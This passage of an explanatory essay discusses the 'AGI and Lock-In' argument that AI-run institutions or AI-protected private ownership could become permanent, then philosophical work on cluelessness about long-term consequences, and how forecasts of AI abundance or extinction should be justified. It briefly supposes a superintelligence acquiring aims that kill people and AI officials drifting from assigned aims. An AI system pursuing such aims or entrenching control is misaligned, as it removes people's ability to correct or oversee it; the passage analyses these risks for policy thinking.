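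Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make some institutions permanent. Regimes have usually ended because rulers died, their successors wanted something else, their subjects rebelled, or a foreign power defeated them. An institution run by AI might avoid all of these. AI officials don't age, and if one drifted from the institution's original aims, the institution could replace it with a stored copy. If the institution controlled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies.

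Computers can already keep information intact for a very long time. Suppose an institution stores its aims in three places, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of damage in a given year. If it compares the copies every year and repairs any that disagrees with the other two, the aims are at risk only when at least two copies are damaged in the same year, a chance of about 0.03%. More copies and more frequent checks make the risk tiny. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could plausibly pursue the same aims for millions of years or longer.

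Their argument assumes that people will learn to build AI systems that reliably pursue the aims they are given, which nobody can do yet. A stored aim also needs interpreting when circumstances change. A rule about cows, for example, gives no guidance once microbes in tanks produce the milk. The authors suggest that the institution could preserve whole minds, human or artificial, and consult them about what the rule was meant to achieve. Popper's argument raises a further doubt, because an institution that lasts a million years will face discoveries its founders could not have imagined, and some might undermine it.

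Even so, a government doesn't have to be convinced that lock-in will happen. Today's choices matter more than usual if there is a serious chance that the next few decades will fix, for a very long time, who owns what or who sets a planner's objective function. People tend to conclude the opposite when they hear that the future can't be foreseen. The argument also applies to private ownership, since a world in which a few families owned all the AI companies and AI police protected their property could be just as permanent.

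### Nobody can trace all the consequences

The longer the effects of a choice last, the less anyone knows about them. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used this to object to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Small acts have enormous effects because they change who is born. If you stop to let a milk lorry pass, the driver behind you gets home a minute later. He and his wife may then conceive a different child, whose descendants could include a tyrant or a great doctor. The effects you can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so you seem to have no idea whether stopping was right.

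Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this case is less worrying than it looks. In *Cluelessness* (2016), she argues that you have no more reason to expect a tyrant if you stop than if you drive on. The unknown effects cancel out in your estimate, so you can decide based on what you know, such as that stopping is polite.

Greaves considers other cases much harder, and the choice between markets and a planner is probably one of them. Dispersed ownership may preserve places from which people can resist a dictator, but competition between owners may also drive a race to build dangerous AI. A single planner could stop the race, but whoever controlled the planner would control everyone's livelihood. There are specific reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, so it would be wrong to assume that they cancel out. She calls this complex cluelessness.

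Some philosophers reply that people should still act on their best guess at the probabilities, since any choice amounts to a guess. But two careful people can study the same evidence and reach opposite guesses. Other philosophers would use a range of probabilities and act only when the whole range favours one option. In the earlier example, waiting is better only if the planner's chance of failure is above 14%, so this rule gives no answer to someone who puts that chance anywhere between 5% and 50%.

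Another reply is to favour choices that leave later people better informed and able to correct mistakes. This supports trials over an immediate switch, though trials have unknown long-term effects too. Lenman himself concludes that the rightness of an act can't depend on its total consequences. On such a view, there can be a good reason not to take a farmer's herd without her consent, whatever happens in a thousand years.

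None of these replies fully solves the problem. But cluelessness does not support neglecting a pension or abolishing markets, because it removes the long-term arguments both for and against doing so. That leaves the effects people can partly foresee, such as whether Ana can pay her rent at 75.

### Hope and doom

People often answer objections by saying that the future is unforeseeable, but make an exception for their own forecast. A supporter of AI planning may argue that nobody today can imagine how a superintelligence would gather local knowledge, yet still predict that it will. A pessimist may predict that a superintelligence will want something that kills us, while also arguing that nobody can know what it would want.

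A forecast of abundance or extinction could still be right, and there may be good arguments for it. Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's win because he knew Kasparov was trying to win and how well he played. Someone who predicts either outcome needs a comparable reason, such as evidence about which aims AI systems acquire in training or about who will control them. Other people can examine that reason, which they can't do with an appeal to mystery.

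Not knowing whether the future holds ruin or plenty doesn't make the two equally likely, nor does it make either unlikely. A minister who dismisses extinction because nobody can prove it is coming makes the same mistake as one who stops funding pensions because nobody can prove they will be needed. Which future is more likely matters a great deal for policy, since a government can try to prevent ruin but has no reason to prevent plenty.

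Ana's formula for how much to save depends only on the total chance that savings won't matter. If she assigns a 15% chance to plenty and a 15% chance to ruin, she should save 41% of her income, exactly as she would if she assigned the whole 30% to either one.
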